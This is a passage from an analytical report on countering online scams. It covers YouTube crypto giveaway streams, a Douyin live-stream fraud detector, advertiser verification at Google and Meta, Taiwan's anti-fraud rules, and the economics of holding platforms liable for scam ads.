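Reporters tend to notice the streams that attract large audiences. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader view, based on a systematic search for giveaway scams. The researchers came from the University of California San Diego, Google (which owns YouTube) and Chainalysis (a company that traces cryptocurrency payments).

The researchers' software monitored YouTube for 26 weeks, from 24 July 2023 to 21 January 2024, apart from 11 days of technical failures. Every 30 minutes it searched for live streams using the names of the 20 largest cryptocurrencies and words such as "musk", "giveaway" and "double". Every seven and a half minutes it recorded two seconds of each stream and collected up to 70 recent chat messages. It read any QR codes in the video, followed the links and visited the landing pages daily. Some pages used cloaking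 to turn away automated visitors, so the researchers disguised the software as an ordinary browser and hid its network address.

The researchers treated a page as suspect if it showed a valid cryptocurrency address and its text or web address contained typical scam words. They checked all 4,611 suspect sites by hand, along with a random sample of 389 sites that showed a cryptocurrency address but none of the scam words. They found no scams in that sample.

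The researchers used the blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions, to look up payments to the scammers' addresses in Bitcoin, Ethereum and Ripple. An address may receive money for other reasons, so they counted a payment to a YouTube scam only if it arrived during a stream or within eight hours of its end. They also excluded payments from known scam addresses, because scammers move money between their own wallets.

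For Twitter (now X), the team started with a list of known scam websites, found the tweets that had promoted them, and counted payments made within a week of a tweet.

| | Twitter, early 2022 | YouTube, July 2023 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lures | 457,248 tweets | 2,069 live streams |
| Accounts or channels | 33,841 | 1,632 |
| Payments close in time to a lure | 671 | 638 |
| Different senders | 528 | 399 |
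| Value of those payments | $2.7 million | $1.9 million |
| Value of all payments to the addresses | $6.6 million | $4.7 million |

On YouTube, about four people sent money for every 100,000 views of a lure, a conversion rate of 0.0039%. A third of the YouTube scam sites with a usable address received nothing. Half of the money on YouTube came from 20 payments averaging about $48,000, while the other 618 payments averaged less than $1,600. The scammers therefore need a very large audience to reach the few people who will send large sums.

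Across both platforms, 58% of the payments came from cryptocurrency exchanges, so the researchers saw exchanges as a promising place to intervene. A typical channel had 16,800 subscribers, but one had 19 million and was probably hijacked. The 2,069 streams were spread across 1,632 channels, so most channels can't have hosted many scams, and closing a channel after its stream may not hinder the scammers much.

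The study did not measure how long YouTube took to remove scam streams. The software recorded which streams were live, but the researchers did not establish whether a stream ended because YouTube removed it or because the scammers had finished. They analysed the data afterwards and reported none of the scams while they were running, so they could not test how quickly YouTube responds to reports. They also did not separate deepfakes from streams that replayed genuine footage. A two-week pilot found no giveaway scams on Twitch, despite earlier reports of them there.

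### What a faster removal would save

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the money at stake per view. If the 399 senders equaled 0.0039% of views, the streams had about 10.2 million views. Dividing $1,932,654 by that number gives about 19 cents per view, or $190 per 1,000 views.

The estimate also depends on how long a stream typically lasts. In the pilot, the researchers kept recording 41 scam streams after a QR code appeared. In most of them, the code stayed on screen continuously, for an average of two hours and a median of 52 minutes. These times only approximate the length of the streams, because the software may have found a stream after it began.

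The table applies these numbers to two invented streams that each gain a steady 1,000 views an hour. One would otherwise have run for two hours and the other for five, like the stream Engadget reported.

| Platform ends the stream after | Viewers lose | Saving if it would have run 2 hours | Saving if it would have run 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $32 | $348 (92%) | $918 (97%) |
| 60 minutes | $190 | $190 (50%) | $760 (80%) |
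| 120 minutes | $380 | $0 | $570 (60%) |

Fast removal could also make the scam unprofitable. The average stream in the study took in about $930. If it ran for two hours and the money came in steadily, stopping it after ten minutes would leave the scammers with about $78, and anyone who had paid more than that for a hijacked channel would lose money.

The dollar amounts are weak evidence because 20 payments made up half of the total, so most streams earn far less than the average and a few earn far more. A single victim who sends $48,000 in the first five minutes would wipe out the benefit of removing a stream quickly.

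Scammers may also inflate the number of viewers. DFRLab recorded the viewer count of the stream it monitored every minute and saw it rise or fall by as many as 20,000. It thought the audience was probably partly fake. If bots made up half of the views in the study, the loss per 1,000 real views would be $380 instead of $190.

Two-thirds of the payments to the YouTube scammers' addresses arrived outside the study's time window. Some may have come from the scammers themselves or from victims who found the page through another lure. Including every payment raises the loss to about $460 per 1,000 views, but ending a stream might not have prevented those extra losses. The fake SpaceX channel's landing page was still online after the channel disappeared in October 2024.

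Results from other streams differ even more. Coinbase customers tried to send about $10 for every viewer of the October 2026 stream, roughly 50 times the study's figure, although the exchange stopped most of the money. The "hundreds" who tried to pay were at least 40 per 100,000 viewers, compared with four senders per 100,000 views in the study. Vakilinia cites a report by the security company Group-IB on 36 streams in February 2022, which drew 165,000 viewers and collected $1.6 million, also about $10 per viewer. Both cases involve unusually successful scams, and viewers aren't the same as views, but they suggest that the study's $190 per 1,000 views could be far too low for the most damaging streams.

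The percentages depend only on when the money arrives, not on the value of a view. If most viewers join at the start because a real rocket is about to launch, ending the stream after an hour saves less than the table shows. The saving is also smaller if the scammers start again on another channel. Some of the accounts Vakilinia found were already running several scam streams at once.

### How long removal takes

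Vakilinia reported the 18 streams to YouTube as soon as they turned up, and YouTube took more than eight hours on average to remove them. Removal that late would have saved nothing in either column of the table, and even the seven-hour stream of June 2024 would already have ended. The eight hours start at the report, so the full time from the start of a stream to its removal was longer.

This was a small test, more than four years ago, and it can't show how quickly YouTube acts now. Total removals don't show this either. YouTube removed 3,850,275 channels in the last three months of 2021, according to a Google transparency report that Vakilinia cites, and automated systems detected more than 90% of the violating videos. Those figures cover every kind of violation and don't show how long each scam ran before it was removed. For live scams, a more useful figure would be the number of views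 each stream received before YouTube ended it, because a short stream with many viewers can do more harm than a long one with almost none.

YouTube's likeness detection would rarely be faster, because it has to wait for the enrolled person to request removal.

Liu and colleagues showed that outsiders could find the scams automatically from brief samples of video and chat. YouTube has the whole stream and the channel's history, so it should be able to do better. But the researchers' automatic rules flagged 4,611 suspect sites, and the final list contained only 343 scam domains. Some of those sites may have shared a domain, but most were probably harmless, and a platform that blocked every stream linked to a suspect site would have interrupted many legitimate broadcasts.

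### How Douyin's detector scores a live stream

*Live or Lie* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for fraud in live streams on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ByteDance developed the detector, AC-MIL ("action-aware capsule multiple instance learning"). It looks for suspicious behaviour by the streamer and the viewers, and doesn't try to recognise faces or decide whether the video is synthetic.

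Multiple instance learning trains a model with labels for groups of items instead of single items. Douyin knew which live rooms had been risky but not which moments or users had made them risky, so the model had to learn to identify those from many examples of risky and normal rooms.

The detector works in five steps:

1. It collects what people do in the first 30 minutes of a stream. Viewers' actions include comments, likes, shares and virtual gifts. For the streamer, the data include transcribed speech and text from the screen, which Douyin samples at intervals. The detector keeps the 50 most active viewers and ignores people who only entered the room.
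2. It converts each action, including any text, into a list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list to take account of the other actions in the room.
3. It divides the half-hour into 18 slots of 100 seconds. Everything one user did in one slot becomes a unit that the researchers call a capsule. With 50 viewers and one streamer, a room can have up to 918 capsules.
4. It links the capsules to look for coordinated behaviour. A link is stronger if two capsules look alike, and it also depends on how they are related. The detector considers whether they come from the same or neighbouring slots, whether they belong to the same user and whether one belongs to the streamer and the other to a viewer.
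5. It summarises the room in four ways, by action, capsule, user and time slot, and combines the summaries into one risk score between 0 and 1.

Before the detector scales the links in the fourth step, it calculates the strength of each one as:

link(*i*, *j*) = similarity(*i*, *j*) × (*w*₁*T* + *w*₂*U* + *w*₃*S* + *w*₄*O*)

*T* is 1 if the two capsules are close in time, *U* is 1 if they belong to the same user, and *S* is 1 if they connect the streamer with a viewer. Otherwise, each is 0. *O* is 1 only if the other three are 0. The detector learns the weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ during training. If a viewer praises an offer just after the streamer makes it, both the time weight and the streamer weight count towards the link.

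In one example, a streamer advertised at-home handicraft work and told viewers to contact an assistant. Several accounts then sent gifts and claimed to have made money from the work. The scammers later charged victims for training and materials, then disappeared. The detector gave high weight to the accounts that became active just after the streamer's pitch. Reviewers can see which users and time slots contributed most to a score, which helps Douyin justify suspending a stream.

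Using data from 13 and 14 July 2025, the researchers compared AC-MIL with two models Douyin was already using. One was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and relied on manually designed statistics about the streamer's history and the room. The other was a Transformer, a type of neural network, which processed all the actions as a single sequence.

| | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | False positive rate at 90% recall |
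|---|---|---|
| AC-MIL | 83.9% | 16.6% |
| Deployed Transformer | 78.6% | 19.1% |
| Deployed XGBoost | 58.1% | 55.1% |

AC-MIL was much better than XGBoost, but it caught only about five more of every hundred risky rooms than the Transformer did. In an earlier test, when the researchers removed the step that links capsules and the summary it produces, recall at the same false positive rate fell by only about one percentage point. The links may matter more for explaining a decision than for making it. Qiao and colleagues compared the models' scores but did not report how quickly Douyin closed the rooms or how much money this saved viewers.

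The detector would also need changes to handle a deepfake Musk stream. The researchers' examples are fake jobs, illegal gambling and fraudulent phone sales, in which planted viewers help to persuade the others. In the June 2024 stream the scammers had turned off comments, and the scam streams in Liu and colleagues' pilot had fewer than ten chat messages each and no interaction between users. The detector's first step would drop bots that only inflate the viewer count, leaving it with the speech and on-screen text. However, a stream with 30,000 viewers and almost no chat messages is itself suspicious.

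Thirty minutes is also a long time for a live scam. If the platform acted as soon as it had the full half-hour of data, it could cut off at most 75% of the hypothetical two-hour stream.

### Why most alarms would be false

The Douyin test makes the detector look more precise than it would be in practice. The researchers used one risky room for every ten normal ones, but their main datasets included all the risky rooms and only a sample of the normal ones. Risky rooms are therefore rarer on the real service, although the researchers do not report how rare.

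As with scam ads, precision falls sharply as risky rooms become rarer. The table shows results for 100 risky rooms, using AC-MIL's recall, rounded to 84%, and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Normal rooms for each risky room | Risky rooms flagged | Normal rooms flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 100 | 46% |
| 100 | 84 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

If there is one risky room per thousand normal ones, automatically ending every flagged stream would close about 119 normal streams for each risky one. Having people check the streams first would take too long to stop a scam while it is live. At two minutes per check, reviewers would need about 336 hours to go through 10,084 flagged rooms and find the 84 risky ones.

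At that ratio, 50% precision would require a false positive rate below 0.1%. A platform could get closer by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more scams. It could also add a second check, such as following the QR code to see whether the page promises to double people's money. If that check kept all 84 risky rooms and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the normal ones, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100 and precision would return to 46%. This assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, which might not be true for a genuine cryptocurrency broadcast.

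### Pausing hijacked channels

Platforms can also save time by restricting a channel before the scam begins. In October 2026 YouTube announced that it would temporarily pause some features on channels where it notices "unusual activity". Rao (2026) reported in *Your YouTube feed might soon be free of fake Mr Beast* that a paused channel can't start a live stream, add custom thumbnails, change playlists or make private videos public. Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours* that the measure also stops new uploads.

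YouTube's security team reviews each case, usually within 24 hours. If it finds that someone has hijacked the channel, the limits stay in place until the owner secures the account again.

YouTube pauses streaming and uploading before the review, which can take a day and would be far too slow for a stream that was already running. If the pause works, the time to removal is effectively zero because the stream never starts. YouTube can also tolerate more mistakes than it could if it deleted channels, because a creator paused by mistake loses at most about a day of streaming and uploading. The channel keeps earning money and its videos generally stay available, although Rijo noted that recent ones may become private.

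How much this helps depends on what YouTube counts as unusual activity, which it has not explained. A gaming channel that changes its name to Tesla and hides 2,000 videos would be an obvious case. Hijackers could make the takeover less obvious by waiting or by changing less, but viewers would be less likely to believe that a channel belonged to Tesla if it still looked like a gaming channel.

The pause is also less effective if, as DFRLab suspects, some owners lent their channels to scammers. YouTube restores access as soon as the real owner confirms that the account is secure, and those owners could confirm it. Scammers can also create their own channel instead of hijacking one, as they did for the SpaceX launch in October 2024.

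## Checking who the advertisers are

A scammer who loses a YouTube channel or an ad account can easily open another. Buying most ads on Facebook or Instagram requires a user account, which takes an email address or phone number and whatever name and birthdate the customer enters. If Meta bans the account, the same person can sign up again with new details, so better detection removes more ads without reducing the number of people who place them.

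Supporters of advertiser verification want to end this cycle by requiring every advertiser to pass an identity check before its ads can run. In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission said the company had failed to detect fake accounts that scammers create to post large numbers of ads, often automatically. It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Check My Ads, a US nonprofit, wants common rules for all platforms because scammers now move from one to the next. The group supports a model law for US states and points out that financial companies already have to know who their customers are, according to *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026).

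In the 2016 US election, Russian advertisers posed as American activists on Facebook, and some paid in roubles. From 2018 Facebook asked political advertisers for a valid identity document and a confirmed US address, and it showed users each advertiser's name and location. Rob Leathern, who ran that programme and left at the end of 2020, told Reuters he had expected the company to verify more advertisers and thought all major platforms should do so.

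Leathern's comments appeared in a December 2025 Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, which Carrier Management republished. According to a 2022 analysis, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they appear. Disabling accounts quickly does little to discourage someone who can open another for free.

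### What a check can establish

Taiwan requires platforms to disclose the name on an individual advertiser's identity document and the area where the person lives, or a company's business name and registered area, according to Global Compliance News (2024). Platforms must verify this information at least four times a year and keep the records for three years so that regulators can inspect them. Suitable methods include digital signatures and FIDO, a login standard that uses a device or security key instead of a password. The rules also cover whoever funds the ad, because the person who submits an ad isn't always the one who benefits from it.

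With this information, a platform can recognise a banned customer who tries to return, and the police have a name to start from. A check would probably have exposed the account that posed as Canada's prime minister, because its operator would have needed the prime minister's identity documents.

Verification covers the advertiser, not the ad. A verified advertiser can get an ad for running shoes approved by Meta, then replace it with a deepfake of a politician. The verified name may also not be that of the person running the ads. A scammer can rent an account from someone with a clean record, submit stolen or forged papers, or hijack the account of a business that passed the check long ago. Repeating the check helps when an account changes hands, but not when its owner is cooperating with the scammers.

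The call centres in the leaked files left the ads to affiliates, so a check would have identified the affiliate, not the call centre. An affiliate could have rented an account for several hundred dollars, less than the fee for a single depositor. Agencies that buy ads for many clients, including Chinese agencies whose accounts have had extra protection at Meta, can also hide the real advertiser.

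### Google's programme and Meta's

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. It also runs a public site where users can look up who is behind an ad.

For financial services, Google also checks the advertiser's credentials against the national regulator's register of authorised companies. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* describes how the company is extending this check from 18 countries to 24 more, which will cover the whole EU and European Economic Area. If advertisers don't complete the check within 30 days, Google restricts their financial ads until they do. Google says the checks have helped it block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide.

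A regulator's warning list is little help when campaign pages use names that aren't on it, as they did for brokers like Mark's. A check against the register rejects any name the regulator has not authorised, including new ones. However, Google has to recognise that an ad is financial before it can apply this check, and scammers use cloaking and swapped images to hide that.

Meta verifies only some advertisers. It may require a check depending on where the ads run, whether the advertiser has broken Meta's rules before and whether scammers often misuse that type of ad. It has also offered voluntary verification to some large advertisers, and it sells a badge that combines an identity check with customer support for up to $349.99 a month. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and, according to Stone, 70% by the end of 2025.

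| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2020, for all advertisers in stages | 2018, for political ads |
| Who has to verify | Eventually everyone | Depends on the country, the advertiser's record and the type of ad |
| Reported coverage | Over 90% of advertisers (2025); over 98% of ads seen in the EU | 70% of ad revenue (end of 2025) |

Google's and Meta's figures are hard to compare because Google counts advertisers and ads, while Meta counts revenue. A few large companies may account for much of the revenue, so a high percentage of revenue from verified advertisers can still leave many small accounts unchecked, likely including scammers' new accounts.

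Despite Google's wider coverage, the European consumer groups that tested how platforms handle reports still found ads on its services that they considered fraudulent.

### How Taiwan made verification compulsory

The best-documented test of compulsory verification is in Taiwan. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, it passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for and got more time, but did not satisfy the government in the following months.

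Taiwan's legislature went further in July 2024 with the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, one of four anti-fraud laws described in a legal guide by Chambers. That September the Ministry of Digital Affairs named the companies the Act would cover, which PPC Land listed as Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line. The law firm Winkler Partners explains in *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* that the Act also requires foreign companies to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan to receive legal documents and help them comply.

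The detailed rules took effect on 30 November 2024, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The companies now had to verify every advertiser, whatever it sold, and remove fraudulent ads within 24 hours of an official notice. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that a company that missed the deadline could face a fine of up to NT$25 million, or about $780,000.

Meta staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that these fines would exceed Meta's total profits there and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. By their estimate, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equalled a year of that income. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers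 before the deadlines.

The fines that followed were much smaller. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million for twice failing to disclose who had made and paid for ads. This was the first penalty for any company under the new rules (Taipei Times, 2025). On 30 June the ministry fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 more cases and blamed a "major systematic oversight" in its ad management (Taipei Times, 2025). A third fine, of NT$2.5 million, followed in August because Meta had not removed false ads within 24 hours of a notice from Taipei's city government. The three fines total NT$18.5 million, which fits the figure of about $590,000 for 2025 that the ministry gave Reuters.

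The August case also shows how incomplete Meta's compliance was more than six months after the rules took effect. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taipei notified Meta of 1,763 infractions on Facebook between 18 June and 14 July. Only 77 were for ads that Meta had failed to remove, and the other 1,686 were for missing information about the advertiser. At $180,000 each, those 1,686 would have cost Meta about $300 million. Meta paid a small fraction of that, so the threat of large fines probably did more to change its behaviour than the fines themselves.

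### Why Taiwan reports 96% and Meta 29%

In December 2025 the ministry told Reuters that a year of stricter regulation had reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and the rate of impersonation ads by 94%. Meta's own tests showed a much smaller effect. In the countries that had made verification compulsory, including Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%.

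Both figures could be right. The ministry counted only the two kinds of scam ad its campaign targeted, while Meta's figure covers scam ads in general. A scammer who switched from fake investments to fake shops would have improved the ministry's figures but not Meta's. Meta also measured the immediate effect, while the ministry looked at a whole year. Reuters reported the ministry's percentages without the number of ads behind them, so it is hard to say how much the choice of starting point matters.

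Taiwan did much more than verify advertisers. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs built an AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform, formed partnerships with private companies to detect scams, and set up a website where the public can report suspected fraud. By July 2026 the site had received more than one million reports, which the authorities had used to get more than 500,000 scam ads and messages taken down, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud*. From May 2025 Taiwan sent Meta removal orders every one or two days, according to the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*.

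Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of 2025, but only after the police asked it to. Officers described an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting. Advertiser verification was already compulsory by then, so it can't have kept those ads out.

By a rough calculation, these other measures may have removed about 94% of the investment scam ads that verification missed. If Taiwan had 1,000 such ads in a given week and verification removed 29% of them, 710 would remain. A 96% fall would leave only 40, so the other measures would have had to remove 670 of the 710.

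Another of Meta's findings in Taiwan also suggests that verification had a moderate effect. Its staff found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as advertisers who had submitted their details. Suppose this means that they broke the rules twice as often per ad. If verified advertisers break the rules at a rate *r*, unverified ones do so at 2*r*. Worldwide, 45% of Meta's ad revenue came from unverified advertisers in 2024. If the split was the same for ads in Taiwan, the average rate was:

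0.55 × *r* + 0.45 × 2*r* = 1.45*r*

If compulsory checks brought everyone down to *r*, rule-breaking would fall by 0.45/1.45, or 31%, close to the 29% in Meta's tests. Even if nobody had been verified beforehand, the fall would be only 50%. These estimates cover all ads that broke Meta's rules, not just scams, and Taiwan's quarterly checks may catch more than the earlier voluntary ones did. But verification alone seems unlikely to have produced a fall of 96%.

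In *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists stronger identity verification for high-risk accounts and better management of blacklists among its aims for 2026.

### Singapore and later adopters

Reuters gave no separate result for Singapore, which also requires verification. In February 2024, Singapore's police reported that more than 90% of people defrauded on social media had met the scammers through Facebook or Instagram. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Home Affairs still complained of the "continued prevalence" of scams on Meta's platforms and planned to broaden its verification measures. There may have been even more scams without verification.

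In June 2025 Meta extended its checks by requiring advertisers of securities in India to verify with the Securities and Exchange Board of India, and in October it expanded verification for campaigns in Thailand. Meta said it was "already seeing signs that it's working", but PPC Land noted that the announcement contained no specific figures. The Taiwanese results therefore cannot be checked against results from either country.

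Other governments did not require verification. Meta feared that Japan would, and removed scam ads that officials there were likely to find in its public ad library. Japan did not introduce the requirement. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", and one of its lobbyists wrote that the regulators had relaxed rules that would have forced Meta to verify financial advertisers. The regulators told Reuters that verification is one of many ways to protect investors and that those who worked on the charter have no power to impose it.

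### Where the blocked ads go

When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often in other countries, without the scammers having to do anything. A staff document from March 2025 described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added that the same would happen to the harm. This is displacement, in which a scam moves to another country, account or platform after someone blocks it in one place.

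Ad spending can shift from one country to another because of how Meta sells ads. An advertiser sets a budget and can choose several countries. Each time someone opens Facebook, an automatic auction decides which ad to show, and Meta's system spends the budget in the auctions where it predicts the best results. If the system can no longer spend the money in one country, it looks for more auctions in the others.

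Suppose a scammer has $900 a day to spend on a fake investment ad in Taiwan, Malaysia and Australia, and 1,000 views cost $5 in each country. After Taiwan blocks the ad, the ad system has to spend 50% more in each of the other two countries. It does this by winning auctions it would previously have lost to other advertisers, so the price there rises to $6 per 1,000 views.

| | Spending before | Views before | Spending after | Views after |
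|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $300 | 60,000 | $0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | $300 | 60,000 | $450 | 75,000 |
| Australia | $300 | 60,000 | $450 | 75,000 |
| Total | $900 | 180,000 | $900 | 150,000 |

A regulator in Taiwan would see the scam disappear. Malaysians and Australians would see it 25% more often, and total views would fall by only 17%. Meta would still earn $900 from the scammer, and it could sell the freed ad space in Taiwan to someone else. Total harm could even rise if people in the other two countries were more likely to pay or had more to lose.

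The example suggests that some of the 29% fall in Meta's tests came from scams moving to other countries. Meta's staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would be relocating scams more than fighting them. Briefing notes for chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also warned that regulators in the countries that received the extra scams would probably crack down in turn. Reuters could not establish whether Zuckerberg read them.

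Under a narrower rule, Meta could hold back an entire campaign if it included Taiwan and the advertiser had not passed the check, but a scammer could avoid this by removing Taiwan from the list. Under global verification, the scammer in the example would have to pass the check to reach anyone in any of the three countries.

Global verification would also change scammers' incentives. Now, a scammer who can't pass in Taiwan may not bother trying, because the ads will still run elsewhere. If every country required a check, stolen papers or a rented account would be worth paying for, since one account that passed could reach victims everywhere. Some scammers would also move to platforms with weaker checks, or to hijacked channels and ordinary posts, which don't require an ad account. The reduction might therefore be smaller than 29% in some places, but less of it would come from scams moving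 to other countries.

### Meta's objections

In November 2024, Meta's staff wrote that know-your-customer policies are "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", and they estimated that Meta could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks. But they were concerned about the cost. They estimated that introducing it everywhere would cost about $2 billion and thought that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%.

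Meta (2026) reported revenue of $164.5 billion for 2024 and $201.0 billion for 2025. The $2 billion would have been about 1.2% of 2024 revenue, and the 4.8% would have been $7.9 billion. Together, these sums equal about a quarter of Meta's revenue growth from 2024 to 2025.

The $7.9 billion also includes income from scammers, which Meta should not want. Reuters had reported that scam ads Meta itself considered "high risk" brought in as much as $7 billion a year. The two figures don't cover the same ads, and some of the loss would come from honest businesses that gave up halfway through the check. But counting lost income from scammers as a cost makes verification look worse than it is.

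The burden on small advertisers is a better objection. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. That is trivial for a large retailer, but a village bakery might spend little more than that on a single ad. Meta told Reuters that it turned the company down because its process took too long, not because of the price. Meta's managers also worried that fewer businesses would buy its paid badge if it verified everyone.

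Stone argued publicly that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best with "other, higher-impact tools". The evidence from Taiwan supports the first claim, since verified advertisers also broke the rules and most of the reported fall probably had other causes. But a measure that removes up to 29% of scam ads is still worth having if it leaves fewer scams for the other tools to handle. Meta had planned to announce in the first half of 2025 that it would verify all advertisers, so that it could set its own definitions and timetable. It postponed the announcement, then cancelled it because its leaders had changed their minds, and staff described the company's position as "reactive only".

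In March 2026, Meta set a target for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). When The Record asked why the target wasn't 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

It is unclear whether Meta will reach the target. Sezen Yeşil, its public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said on 19 November 2026 that 50% of its advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Yeşil may have been speaking only of Türkiye, and the figure counts advertisers, not revenue. If the figure is worldwide, verified advertisers could still account for much more than half of Meta's revenue, but half of its advertisers had not yet shown who they were.

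Meta says the other 10% of revenue will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. Ten per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $20 billion, nearly three times the $7 billion a year that Reuters reported for high-risk scam ads. Meta could therefore meet its target while still selling all of those ads to unverified customers. Whether that happens will depend on how well Meta can identify low-risk advertisers, since a scammer opening a new account can claim to run a low-risk business.

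## Making platforms pay for the fraud they carry

Meta would have more reason to identify low-risk businesses accurately if its mistakes cost it money. When a celebrity-bait ad succeeds, the victim loses money, a bank sometimes refunds part of it, and the platform keeps the ad revenue. Supporters of platform liability, such as Martin Lewis, argue that a company in this position will always spend too little on stopping fraud. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality, and governments usually deal with externalities by fining the company responsible or making it compensate the people it harmed.

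### What Meta earns from scam ads

Most of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters. The stories about them appear in full in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. That December its staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

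The ads that presented the most legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months. They included ads that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or consumer brand, which covers celebrity-bait ads, although Reuters gave no separate figure for those. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Its staff concluded that the income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

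Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta later found the true share was lower, but declined to give the new figure. This is plausible, since any attempt to count every suspicious ad will include honest ones. The objection does less to undermine the $3.5 billion, which comes from a much narrower group of ads. The 10.1% covers illegal gambling and banned products as well as scams.

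Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that comes from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Because Meta's revenue is growing, its income from these sources would fall by less than their share. Meeting the 2025 target would have reduced the share by 28% but the income by only about 12%, to about $14.7 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue that year.

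Meta's experience in China is evidence that the company has tried too little to stop scam ads. A large income from these ads wouldn't prove that by itself, because fraud is hard to stop. Chinese businesses, which can advertise to people abroad, brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team reduced that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. The seven-point rise was worth roughly $1.3 billion a year.

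Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But in May 2025, when staff discussed whether to punish the large Chinese agencies behind a new spike in banned ads, one employee said "the revenue impact is too high". Meta stopped using some of the measures it already had that could halve the problem in China.

### How large a fine would have to be

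Leaving scam ads up pays a platform as long as:

(1 − *s*) × *R* > *p* × *F*

*R* is the platform's yearly income from scam ads it could remove, and *s* is the share of that income it would recover by selling the space to other advertisers. *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance of paying it in a given year. The left side is the income the platform keeps by doing nothing, and the right side is the expected penalty.

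For Meta, *R* is about $7 billion and *F* is at most $1 billion. If no other advertiser wanted the space, Meta would still be $6 billion better off paying a $1 billion fine every year than removing the ads. Removal would be cheaper only if Meta could replace at least 86% of the income by selling the space to other advertisers. The table shows the fine needed at different probabilities.

| Chance of a fine in any one year | Fine needed if Meta loses all the income | Fine needed if Meta wins back half |
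|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 50% | $14 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $28 billion | $14 billion |
| 10% | $70 billion | $35 billion |

The inequality leaves out the costs of enforcement and of removing honest ads by mistake, both of which make doing nothing more attractive. It also leaves out the users and advertisers a platform might lose if it is full of scams. Stone's main argument, that Meta fights fraud because neither group wants it, implies that this loss would be large. Even so, Meta's staff compared the income with the likely fines when they discussed strategy.

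Penalty bids, which make suspected scammers pay more to win an ad auction, add to a platform's income. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that they are as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to keep scammers away.

A duty to compensate victims would be far more expensive than a fine. Even if the Sapphire call centres' affiliates had spent their whole fee on ads, the platforms would have earned about $1 for every $14 victims lost. Refunding one-fourteenth of the losses would have wiped out that revenue. The ratio comes from a single criminal network, and many victims never make a claim, but it explains why Meta worried more about compensation than fines. One internal analysis put the cost of liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion.

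### What the laws require

Lawmakers have chosen different events to trigger a platform's liability, and most of their laws still leave the loss with the victim.

| Law | What makes the platform liable | Who bears the loss | Stage by December 2026 | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | Victim or bank | Preliminary finding against Meta | None yet |
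| EU payment rules | Leaving up fraudulent content after a report | Platform repays the bank that refunded the victim | Provisional agreement in November 2025 | None yet |
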